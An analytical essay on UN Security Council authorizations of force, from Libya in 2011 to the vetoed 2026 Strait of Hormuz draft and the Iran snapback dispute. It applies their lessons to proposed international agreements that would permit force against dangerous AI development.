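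Bahrain tried several compromises. It deleted the reference to Chapter VII, narrowed the area to the strait and adjacent waters, and proposed a time limit of at least six months. It then replaced "all necessary means" with "all defensive means necessary", which appeared to satisfy France, according to AFP's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Finally, it dropped the authorization. The text put to a vote on 7 April demanded that Iran stop attacking ships and "strongly encouraged" states to coordinate defensive efforts, including escorts.

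Russia and China vetoed it anyway. Eleven members voted in favour, one more than had supported Resolution 1973, while Colombia and Pakistan abstained.

### How Russia and China used Libya in 2026

Both ambassadors cited Libya when explaining their vetoes. Vassily Nebenzia of Russia reminded the Council of the "distorted" Resolution 1973 and said that Russia had lost trust then in states that promoted force behind "noble pretexts and vague language" (the Russian Mission to the UN's *Explanation of vote by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia after the UNSC Vote*). Fu Cong of China said that the Council had "lessons to learn from issues such as Libya and the Red Sea" (the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Explanation of Vote by China's Permanent Representative to the UN* (2026)).

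Fu's second example is from January 2024, when the Council demanded that the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, stop attacking ships in the Red Sea, and took note of states' right to defend their vessels. The Council did not authorize force. The United States and Britain bombed Houthi targets the next day, claiming self-defence. The Hormuz draft also affirmed states' right to defend their ships, so China had a specific reason to fear that governments would treat a resolution that did not authorize force as if it did.

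Nebenzia's history is less convincing. If Russia's trust had run out in 2011, it would not have voted for French drafts authorizing force in Mali and the Central African Republic, or for a European one on the high seas off Libya. Russia also told the Council that it had "seen no room" for amending the Hormuz text, so better limits would probably not have won its vote. Nebenzia even argued that one of the limits, a clause suggested by Colombia and France requiring participating states to obey the laws of war, proved the sponsors had force in mind.

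Nebenzia's objection about consent was more consistent with Russia's votes since 2011. Part of the strait lies in Iran's territorial waters, and he complained that the draft would have expanded security operations without the agreement of the coastal states. Iran did not agree, and its ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, warned that governments could use a "dangerously broad and abusive interpretation" of the text to justify more force.

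Russia and China had strong reasons to veto the Hormuz draft that did not depend on Libya. When the Council voted on Resolution 1973, nobody was bombing Gaddafi's forces yet. When it voted on the Hormuz draft in April 2026, the United States, which backed the draft, had been at war with Iran for more than five weeks, and President Donald Trump was threatening that day that "a whole civilization will die" if Iran did not open the strait. A resolution that blamed only Iran and encouraged naval escorts would have strengthened one side in that war, however carefully its sponsors worded it. The Russian and Chinese ambassadors spent far more of their speeches on the American and Israeli attack than on Libya.

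The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, lists Libya among China's main concerns and argues that Trump's threats made Beijing more afraid that the resolution could become a cover for regime change. It also says that a veto weakens the one global security body in which China has equal standing with the United States. China wanted the war to end before a recession cut demand for its exports, and before Trump's planned visit to Beijing. A text that Iran would have resented might have made it harder for China to mediate.

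### After the April veto

Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, said that the veto did not stop the United States from defending itself or its allies. Nebenzia had also said that states could protect their ships without a resolution, under the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter. Six days after the vote, the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports, according to *Iran's UN envoy says Persian Gulf security cannot be ensured at expense* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran calls the blockade an act of aggression. The Council had approved neither the blockade nor the war.

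On 16 April Fu defended the veto in the General Assembly, which has had to debate every veto since 2022. He said that resolutions must not "grant a license to the use of force", according to the UN's account of the meeting.

In May Bahrain and the United States proposed a narrower draft. It demanded that Iran stop its attacks, and dealt with mines and the tolls Iran was charging ships (Global Issues, *Bahrain and US float Security Council resolution on the Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Two weeks later it had still not come to a vote. France drafted a resolution for an international mission to restore shipping, and revived the idea in September with the United States. Diplomats told Reuters that the new text would try to separate the security of the strait from the wider quarrel with Iran (Irish, *France mulls new UN Security Council resolution on Hormuz, diplomats say*, 2026). Russia and China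 used their vetoes again that month to block the renewal of an expert panel on sanctions against Iran.

The Council does not appear to have voted on the French text by early December, when Iran was still restricting traffic through the strait and the American blockade continued.

### Whether there was a consensus to lose

Before Libya, the Council had rarely authorized force against a government that objected, so the 2026 vetoes do not look like the end of an established practice. Of the earlier cases that Tladi lists, North Korea in 1950 and Iraq in 1990 had each invaded a neighbour, and Somalia in 1992 had no functioning government. The Korean vote succeeded only because the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council. In 1994 the Council authorized an American-led force to remove Haiti's military rulers, but the elected president they had overthrown supported it from exile.

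Before March 2011, the Council had never authorized force to protect people from their own functioning government without the agreement of someone it recognized as the country's leader. It first did so in Libya, in unusually favourable circumstances, and a single vote with five abstentions is poor evidence of a consensus.

The objection is right about practice, but UN members had endorsed the responsibility to protect in 2005, and Russia and China showed by abstaining in the Libyan vote that they would sometimes let others use force to uphold it. They have not done so for a comparable operation since.

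States have seldom asked the Council to repeat the Libya authorization. The closest attempt came in August 2013, after the chemical attack near Damascus. Britain, still led by David Cameron, gave the other permanent members a draft resolution authorizing "all necessary measures" to protect Syrian civilians from chemical weapons. Russia and China opposed it, and Britain never put it to a vote. The day after Britain shared the draft, the House of Commons refused to support military action, so the draft may have failed less because of Libya than because Britain itself was not prepared to fight.

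Over Hormuz, the Gulf states' position was closer to Kuwait's in 1990 than to that of Benghazi's residents in 2011, because Iran was attacking other countries and foreign ships. The Council authorized force against Iraq in 1990, with the Soviet Union in favour and China abstaining. But Iraq had invaded Kuwait unprovoked, while Iran closed the strait after the United States and Israel attacked it, so the veto does not show that Russia and China would also protect a government that started a war.

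## Rules that could keep an authorization within its purpose

In 2026, when dealing with the Strait of Hormuz, Britain and France asked for the kind of precise limits they had left out of Resolution 1973. Careful wording helps, but the states carrying out an operation interpret it first, and other governments may disagree with their interpretation. It then matters who has the power to end the operation.

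### The reverse veto

Because Resolution 1973 had no end date, only a new resolution could stop the campaign. France, the United Kingdom and the United States could each have vetoed that resolution, even if the other fourteen members of the Council had voted for it.

A permanent member can use its veto to prolong a measure that most other members no longer want. Lawyers call this the reverse veto, as distinct from an ordinary veto, which blocks a new measure. David Caron, an American law professor, analysed it in the *American Journal of International Law* in 1993, when the obvious example was the sanctions that the Council had imposed on Iraq in 1990. Those sanctions lasted until May 2003, after the United States and Britain had overthrown the Iraqi government.

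Because of the reverse veto, Russia and China had far more influence over the Libya resolution before the vote, when either could have blocked it alone, than afterward.

In their encyclopedia article *Collective Security* (2013), de Wet and Wood describe the UN Charter's system for enforcement as an "opt-in procedure", in which nobody may use force on the Council's behalf until the Council has voted for it. They criticize the idea that regional organizations could act first and leave the Council to stop them, because a permanent member that quietly approves of the operation could veto any attempt to do so. An authorization without an end date creates a similar problem, since a permanent member could veto an attempt to end it, although the operation at least begins legally.

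But the reverse veto was probably not the reason the Libyan campaign continued. Before October 2011, no member called a vote on a resolution to end it, and the critics did not have nine votes. Russia had faced the same problem in March 1999, when it proposed a resolution condemning NATO's bombing over Kosovo. Only China and Namibia joined Russia in supporting it, so the draft would have failed even without a veto.

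Bodies outside the Council can do little to keep an authorization within its purpose. According to *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law* (Vinuesa, 2009), a report for an association of international lawyers, no court routinely reviews the Council's decisions. Vinuesa accepts that the International Court of Justice could in theory declare an authorization void, if it had jurisdiction and the Council had exceeded its powers or violated one of international law's most basic rules. But such a ruling would address whether the authorization was valid, and most of the complaints about Libya are about how states used it.

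The General Assembly cannot take over either. Article 12 of the Charter bars it from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. Some members of the same association thought the Assembly could exercise the Council's enforcement powers when the Council was paralysed, but Vinuesa rejects this.

### Blokker's and de Wet's tests

Niels Blokker and Erika de Wet look for limits within the authorization itself, starting from the idea that the Council may let states carry out a decision to use force but may not hand over responsibility for it. Blokker thinks the Council has delegated too much if it gives volunteer states almost unlimited discretion. He admits that, on a strict reading, the Charter does not oblige the Council to control these states more closely, and he bases his case on the Charter's purpose and the Council's practice.

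Blokker's three tests are a narrow purpose, a time limit and a duty to report comprehensively. Tladi reads them as factors to weigh together, so an authorization that failed one would not automatically be invalid.

Blokker would consider a mandate simply to restore international peace and security too broad. Resolution 678 authorized force against Iraq in 1990 for almost exactly that purpose, as well as to liberate Kuwait, and the United States and Britain relied on it again when they invaded Iraq in 2003. A mandate to protect civilians is narrow enough to meet his standard, unless protecting them is taken to include choosing their government.

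Resolution 1973 had no time limit. De Wet offers a partial substitute, which she calls a functional limit: an authorization should expire when states have achieved its purpose. This can work quite well when the purpose is to reverse an invasion, because everyone can see whether the invader has left. In Libya it brings back the original dispute over the resolution's purpose. Someone thinking mainly of Benghazi could say the purpose was achieved within days, while someone thinking of Misrata could say it was not achieved before the summer. Obama, Cameron and Sarkozy wrote that it would not be achieved until Gaddafi had gone.

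The resolution required states to inform the Secretary-General of the measures they took, and required him to report to the Council within seven days and then every month. But a report could list sorties and targets without explaining how each kind of target threatened civilians. A stricter clause could have required NATO to explain the attacks on retreating troops or television transmitters, but the Council would still have had no easy way to act on a bad explanation.

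De Wet also has a test for when an authorization lapses for lack of Council support. It lapses if more than half of the permanent members withdraw their support, or if seven or fewer of the fifteen members still support the operation. She designed the test with the reverse veto in mind, so it does not require the Council to pass a resolution.

In May 2011 neither condition was met. Only two of the five permanent members objected. Tladi counts six doubters among the fifteen members (Brazil, China, Germany, India, Russia and South Africa), so two of the nine remaining supporters would have had to change their minds for the authorization to lapse. He wonders why de Wet sets the minimum at eight when the Council needs nine votes to authorize force. With a minimum of nine, the campaign would still have been legal, but the loss of any one supporter would have made it illegal.

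Counting supporters is also less exact than counting votes. Germany, one of the doubters, had hosted the April meeting at which NATO agreed to continue the campaign, and Russia criticized the bombing and called for Gaddafi to go within the same month. Tladi's figure is a fair estimate, but no official body kept count. If one more government had complained in a debate, France and Russia would have disagreed about whether it had withdrawn its support.

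The Council also does not have to include any of these limits. A resolution authorizing force has no required format or content, according to the publisher's description of *The United Nations Security Council and the Authorisation of Force* (2025), a legal study of eighty years of resolutions. States that want limits have to negotiate them before the vote.

### How a sunset clause could change a vote

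A sunset clause ends an authorization on a fixed date unless the Council renews it. This removes the reverse veto, because the operation's supporters have to win another vote to continue it. Most authorizations since Libya have had an end date, as did many earlier ones.

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, helps explain why a skeptical state might accept a resolution with such a clause but veto it without one.

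Suppose that a state can either veto a resolution or let it pass. If it vetoes, it gains and loses nothing. If it lets the resolution pass and the operation stays limited, it gains *b*, perhaps because a massacre does not happen. If the mandate expands, it loses *c*. The state thinks that the mandate will expand with probability *p*, so its expected result from consenting is:

(1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *c*

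This is positive when *p* is less than *b* / (*b* + *c*), so the state should consent only if it thinks expansion is less likely than that.

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 40, the limit is 10/50, or 0.2, so the state will veto if it sees more than a one in five chance that the mandate will expand. A sunset clause limits how long the state would have to put up with an expanded mandate, because it could veto a renewal. If this cuts the loss from 40 to 10, the limit rises to 10/20, or 0.5, and the state can consent even if it thinks expansion is almost as likely as not. The clause may also reduce *p*, since commanders who need another vote in three months have a reason to stay within the mandate.

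The basic model does not fit March 2011 very well, because Russia let the resolution pass even though it thought the text dangerous. One explanation is that a veto would also have harmed Russia by angering the Arab League. If the harm from a veto is 10, the limit without a sunset clause rises from 0.2 to (10 + 10)/50, or 0.4, so a state under that sort of pressure may accept a risk it would otherwise refuse.

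In the model, a sunset clause also fails if a state sees no benefit in even a limited operation. Then *b* is zero, so the limit is zero, and no reduction in *c* will win the state's consent. Russia probably saw almost no benefit in any serious pressure on Assad. The clause also fails if the state is almost certain that the mandate will expand. During the Hormuz negotiations, Bahrain offered a time limit of at least six months, and Russia and China still objected. The model cannot show whether they distrusted the sponsors too much for a time limit to help or simply did not want the operation.

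Elected members gain less than permanent members from a clause that makes an authorization expire unless the Council renews it, because they cannot veto a renewal. South Africa could have voted against a renewal in 2011, but it would have needed other members' votes to block it.

### The cost of renewal votes

A time limit can reassure a doubting state, but it also lets an opponent with a veto stop an operation halfway through by blocking renewal. If Resolution 1973 had lasted 90 days, it would have expired on 15 June 2011, two months before the rebels reached Tripoli. Government forces were still shelling Misrata at the end of June. If Russia had vetoed a renewal, NATO would have had to stop protecting the city or continue illegally.

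Gaddafi would also have known the expiry date. He could have waited it out, or observed a ceasefire in early June to make renewal look unnecessary and then attacked once the aircraft had left. The rebels might have rushed their offensive to finish before the deadline. These objections are serious, especially in a case like Misrata, where protection would have stopped in the middle of a siege.

On the other hand, a vote in June would have forced the intervening governments to bargain. Russia could have offered to vote for renewal if NATO stopped supporting rebel offensives, or if the rebels agreed to the African Union's ceasefire talks. The intervening governments already accepted regular renewals within NATO, where only their allies took part. NATO approved its operation for 90 days at a time, and its members renewed it on 1 June and 21 September.

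As a compromise, Caron proposed a clause in the original resolution that would let a specified majority end the measure, with no permanent member able to veto that decision. The table compares such a clause with the other rules, using Tladi's count of nine supporters and six doubters in May 2011.

| Rule | How the operation ends | Result in May 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1973 as adopted | The Council passes a resolution ending it, subject to veto | Continues, since the doubters lack nine votes and face three vetoes |
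| De Wet's test | Three permanent members withdraw support, or no more than seven of all fifteen members still support it | Continues |
| Clause allowing nine members to end it, with no veto | Nine members vote to stop | Continues unless three supporters join the doubters |
| Sunset clause | The Council does not renew it | Continues only if all nine supporters vote to renew and neither Russia nor China vetoes |

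Under a clause like Caron's, a doubting state would give up the power to stop the operation alone, but it could stop it by persuading other members. That would have suited South Africa, Brazil and India better than the reverse veto did, and the rebels in Misrata would not have depended on a Russian vote. It is less clear whether the clause would have satisfied Russia, because Russia's advantage in the Council is that it can block something without a majority.

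A drafter could also phase out an authorization. For example, if the Council failed to renew a resolution, its terms could let aircraft defend towns already under siege for another month but ban support for new offensives. Both sides would have to agree on which towns were under siege, but that is an easier question than whether Gaddafi could ever be trusted.

### A committee to interpret the mandate

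Time limits do not settle what a mandate means while it is in force. Hostovsky-Brandes and Zemach (2013), in *Controlling the Execution of a Security Council Mandate to Use Force*, argue that the Libyan campaign caused a "severe crisis of trust" among the permanent members. They propose a committee that would interpret the mandate and spell out what its interpretation meant for the operation. States using force would have to comply unless the Council explicitly decided otherwise.

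Under the plan, the Council could overrule the committee only by passing a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. If the committee had ruled in April 2011 that NATO could not support rebel offensives, France, Britain and the United States would have needed such a resolution, and Russia could have vetoed it.

Hostovsky-Brandes and Zemach say they designed the reform to limit its political disadvantages for the permanent members and for states using force. That may be optimistic. The United States added the word "notwithstanding" to Resolution 1973 to keep its options open, and is unlikely to welcome a committee with the power to restrict them. States would also dispute who sat on the committee. Its members would depend heavily on the intervening governments for intelligence, since those governments would know the most about why they had chosen each target.

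Unlike sunset clauses, the proposal addresses the problem that the states doing the bombing are the first to judge whether they are allowed to do it.

### The Iran snapback

The Council has tried a different kind of rule with Iran, one that let sanctions return without the usual vote. In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which provided for lifting the sanctions in six earlier resolutions and included a procedure for restoring them, known as "snapback".

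Snapback was an advance authorization, meaning permission agreed before a crisis to take specified action if specified conditions are met. It differed from Resolution 1973 because it concerned sanctions, not military force, and the restored sanctions would bind every UN member. But it dealt with the same difficulty, that a permanent member might block the Council when the time came to act.

It worked in steps:

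1. A state that was party to the deal notified the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another party.
2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
3. If the Council did not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions returned automatically.

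Normally, governments that wanted sanctions on Iran would have needed nine votes and no Russian or Chinese veto. Under snapback, sanctions would return unless Iran's supporters won nine votes for a resolution to keep them lifted, and the United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution. Russia and China had in effect given up their veto over these sanctions, but only until 18 October 2025, when the procedure would expire if nobody had used it.

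The United States tried to use the Iran nuclear deal's snapback provision in August 2020, two years after President Trump had withdrawn from the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected that a state that had left the deal could no longer claim a party's rights under it. The Council's president took no action, and President Biden's administration withdrew the American claim in 2021.

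On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, sent their own notification. They accused Iran of stockpiling highly enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limits and restricting inspections. They offered to delay snapback if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran had stopped cooperating with inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that June.

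On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision by six months failed by the same margin. Neither result depended on the veto, because both texts fell well short of the nine votes needed to pass.

Russia and China nevertheless rejected the outcome. They argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits, and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. In their view, the notification was invalid and Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October. France maintains that the old sanctions returned on 27 September 2025, as the UN Secretary-General had acknowledged.

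Snapback solved the voting problem, but it let a notifying state judge for itself whether another party had seriously broken the deal. The Council also had no agreed way to decide whether that state had the right to complain. The 2020 and 2025 disputes were both about who could use the procedure and how. Clearer drafting could have helped, for example by stating whether a state that left the deal kept its rights. It would have been harder to write a rule that Russia and China would still accept after relations with the West broke down over Ukraine.

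The dispute returned to the Council in September 2026. Resolution 1929, one of the restored resolutions, provided for a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, and the panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September. The United States proposed a one-year extension, according to Euronews' *UN Security Council fails to adopt US-backed Iran sanctions resolution* (2026). On 17 September, eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it.

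Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that Russia objected even to holding the meeting, arguing that the Iranian nuclear issue had left the Council's agenda when Resolution 2231 expired. The United States accused Russia and China of trying to "stifle reporting" that would implicate them, and Britain accused them of shielding Iran while it accelerated uranium enrichment.

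Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they could end the panel because it needed a renewal vote. In March 2024, Russia had vetoed the renewal of the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea, which closed the panel but left the sanctions formally in place. Anyone writing an advance authorization would have to decide which parts should continue automatically, because a permanent member could end any part that needs renewal.

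After the vote, the American delegation said it would stop trying to set up the Iran panel and concentrate on appointing a chair for the sanctions committee and updating the list of people and companies under sanctions. The United States and its allies can still enforce the sanctions themselves, but Russia and China do not accept that any are in force.

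## Authorizing action against dangerous AI development in advance

Snapback covered only sanctions. Some researchers want governments to agree in advance on much stronger measures, including military force, against anyone who tries to build a dangerously powerful AI. Like the Council in March 2011, those governments would have to work out how to permit force for one purpose without permitting it for others.

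These researchers want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. Developers create AI models in training runs, in which large numbers of specialized chips do calculations for weeks or months. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so treaty proposals usually limit the number of calculations used to train it rather than its abilities. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of such a treaty and borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

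### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a much more detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary.

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by consensus, and a technical body would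 track the chips and adjust the limits.

Article XII allows a member to take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that a state or company, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing AI hardware. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must also publish a statement that identifies its targets and commits it to stop once stated conditions are met.

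Scher and colleagues were plainly concerned about abuse. They forbid members to use Protective Actions as a pretext for regime change, seizing territory or resources, or pursuing wider military aims, whereas Resolution 1973 barred only an occupation force. The precedents they cite for the article include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, but not Libya.

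Under Article XII, a state would not need a vote before using force, so it would still judge for itself whether its evidence was credible. Scher and colleagues hope their dispute procedure, with deadlines of hours and days, is fast enough for members to wait for a ruling, but Article XII does not require them to.

The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus. If American aircraft bombed a data centre, China apparently could not obtain a finding against the United States without American agreement, and the United States would have the same difficulty after a Chinese strike. Either country could also veto the technical body's decisions. If that body had to certify that a threat was over, the country doing the bombing could veto the certification, which would recreate the reverse veto. An earlier version, *Article XII* on the website of the book *If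 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also required the council to report its review to a conference of all the parties, but the November draft dropped this requirement.

The legal basis is also weak. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also stop an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not an armed attack, and its danger is still a prediction. The treaty's members could accept some measures against themselves by signing, but the treaty could not take away the rights of a country that had not joined, and Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other treaties. To authorize force against such a country, the treaty's members would need a Security Council resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto.

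### Enforcement by treaty or by threat

The draft grew out of the same campaign as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They write in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, that signatories may have to use military force against a state determined to press ahead. They expect this to be rare, because a government that understood the danger would want the ban for its own safety, and a leader who disagreed would hesitate to defy all the major powers.

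They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as evidence that such enforcement has worked before. It is a poor precedent for a treaty, because the Security Council had not authorized the strike and Iran responded by ending its cooperation with inspectors, which left outside governments knowing less about its uranium than before. Eight months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. An agreement on AI would depend even more heavily on inspectors, and a single air strike could end their access to the country that most needed monitoring.

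*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues against building any military enforcement into a treaty. It quotes Yudkowsky's 2023 advice to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and replies that once leaders knew how dangerous a race to superintelligence was, fear of the resulting conflict might be enough to hold them back. That could be true of leaders who share the fear, but Article XII is written mainly for leaders who do not.

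*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence in which states act without permission. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try. The paper presents this as a way to restrain rivals without long treaty negotiations. Its steps of escalation run from data centres to power plants and eventually to targets unrelated to AI.

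A saboteur acting without a mandate cannot be accused of exceeding one, but the state under attack has no text setting limits on the attacks. It has to guess where they will stop, possibly while its power stations are failing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missile strikes.

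### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are discussing much weaker measures than any of these. On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also said that the aviation, medicine and nuclear energy industries had earned trust because governments held them to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

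Two weeks earlier, France had gathered six countries and ten companies behind a declaration on AI safety. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed. The United States and China did not, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. MIRI wants to put the United States and China in charge of a worldwide ban, but they have not joined this declaration, which does not include a ban.

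When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI with each other, with the next exchange due by November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese statement simply says "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

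This resembles an early step in MIRI's proposed path to its agreement. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the two countries first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each can verify. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the full agreement does not exist. The Libyan case is still worth applying to the agreement now, because drafters have more time to think about limits before a crisis than the Council had on 17 March 2011.

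### How a broad permission could widen

Suppose that governments had adopted the following clause, invented here for illustration:

> Member states may take all necessary measures to stop any unapproved training run of more than 10²⁴ operations.

This looks much more precise than the protection of civilians because it contains a number. But a medium-sized country outside the agreement could start such a run, refuse inspection, and lose the data centre to an air strike.

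The strike may not end the training run. Developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model so that they can restart after a fault, and a saved copy fits on portable storage. The country also has spare chips, which its engineers spread among several buildings. The intervening states do not know which buildings, but they know which power station supplies the district, so they bomb the station. This stops the chips and cuts off power to homes and hospitals.

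Next they turn to a plant that makes chips. Its chips are not used in the current run, but the clause covers "any" unapproved run, and replacement chips would make another one possible. William Hague used similar reasoning about retreating Libyan troops. By this stage the test is whether a factory could contribute to a later breach, which is true of a large part of an industrial economy.

The country's leader then announces that the programme will restart as soon as the bombing ends. The intervening governments publish a joint article denying that they are trying to remove him by force and saying that nobody can be safe from superintelligence while he is in power. Some of these governments begin to arm his opponents. The governments may be sincere, as British officials seem to have been in 2011.

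The words "necessary" and "stop" could widen the authorization even if everyone read the number correctly. It could widen further than in Libya because of what the intervening states believe is at stake. Dapo Akande's test for Resolution 1973 was whether the overall force went beyond what the objective required. If the objective is to prevent human extinction, a government that believes in the danger will find almost no target disproportionate, while one that thinks the danger slight will consider bombing even the first power station excessive. In Libya, governments disagreed about whether a massacre was coming but agreed on what a massacre would be, and they may not have that kind of agreement about the danger from AI.

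Article XII is much narrower than this clause. Besides AI hardware, it allows attacks only on "specific facilities or assets directly enabling AI development". This would probably exclude a public power station, though a lawyer could argue that electricity directly enables training. It also requires members to limit harm to civilians and essential services, but only where practical and "subject to mission requirements".

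The ban on regime change also has a weakness, because it forbids using a Protective Action as a pretext, which means a false reason. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer defended the Libyan campaign by arguing that removing Gaddafi was a necessary means of protecting civilians. A state could sincerely argue that removing a government was likewise necessary to prevent superintelligence. The words "strictly limited to preventing" superintelligence would not settle the matter, because the state would claim to be doing exactly that.

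### The same clause with limits

A drafter who had studied Libya could replace the single sentence with five provisions. The numbers are only examples:

1. **Trigger.** Force is available only if an expert panel finds that a named site is carrying out, or is equipped and preparing to carry out, an unapproved training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, and the government there has refused inspectors entry for 24 hours.
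2. **Judge.** The panel decides within three days by a two-thirds majority. Experts from the accusing and accused states do not vote.
3. **Target.** States may disable the chips, and the cooling and electrical equipment inside the site's perimeter, by the least destructive means likely to work. They may not attack public power supplies, chip plants or political leaders.
4. **End.** The permission expires after fourteen days, or earlier if inspectors confirm that the chips are off. Extending it, or acting against another site, requires a new finding by the panel.
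5. **Wider aims.** States using the permission may not try to remove a government or arm its opponents, and may not make a leader's departure a condition for stopping.

The last clause forbids the conduct whatever the motive, without using the word "pretext". The ban includes the kind of demand that the three leaders made in their joint article of April 2011.

| | Resolution 1973 | Article XII of the MIRI draft | Redrafted clause |
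|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers force | A threat of attack on civilians or populated areas | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence in breach of the limits | A panel's finding and a refused inspection |
| Who judges the facts | The states using force | The state using force, with a later review by the Executive Council | The panel, beforehand |
| Permitted targets | Not listed | AI hardware and facilities directly enabling AI development | Equipment at one named site |
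| What ends the permission | A new Council resolution, subject to veto | Certification, loss of the chips, or the acting state's own decision | Fourteen days, or confirmation that the chips are off |
| Wider aims | Bars an occupation force | Bars regime change and other aims as a pretext, and permanent occupation | Bars removing a government, whatever the reason |

Because the panel decides on extensions, no permanent member of the Security Council could end the operation early by vetoing a renewal. A short time limit also suits this task better than it would have suited the protection of Misrata, because disabling a building takes less time than protecting a besieged city.

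The panel would be most useful where inspectors already had access. At a secret site it would depend on intelligence from the accusing governments, which would choose what to share. It also could not stop a state that was determined to use force. In early 2003 UN inspectors in Iraq reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the United States and Britain invaded anyway. A negative finding can still make the breach clear to everyone else, whereas after Libya lawyers could not agree on where the breach had begun.

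Some supporters of a ban would probably reject the redraft as too weak. A government that lost its chips at one site could start again at another, and each new site would need a new finding. Permission covering the whole programme would be more effective at stopping superintelligence, but it would also be much closer to permission for a war. A drafter might still accept the weaker version because, under the model of consent in the previous section, a doubting government is more likely to agree when the worst outcome is the loss of a building.

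### Whether a threshold is easier to judge than a threat

Scher and colleagues chose numerical limits partly to avoid arguments over the meaning of words. One of their precedents is the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That limit did not prevent disputes over compliance. The two sides had to estimate the size of each other's explosions largely from distant seismic readings, and in the 1980s Washington repeatedly accused Moscow of probably exceeding the limit. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure the explosions.

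AI chips are easier to check than a distant explosion if inspectors can reach them. The chips are expensive, a few companies make nearly all of them, and a large training run needs thousands. An inspector with the code and the records can work out how many operations a run used, while nobody could measure a threat to Benghazi in that way.

But crossing the threshold is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues report that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and none had caused a catastrophe. They set the limit that low to leave a margin, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Article II of the draft treaty on the book's website goes further by requiring members to assume that unauthorized development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. That makes a breach easier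 to prove, but it also means a state could bomb a company for something dozens of developers had done openly a year or two earlier.

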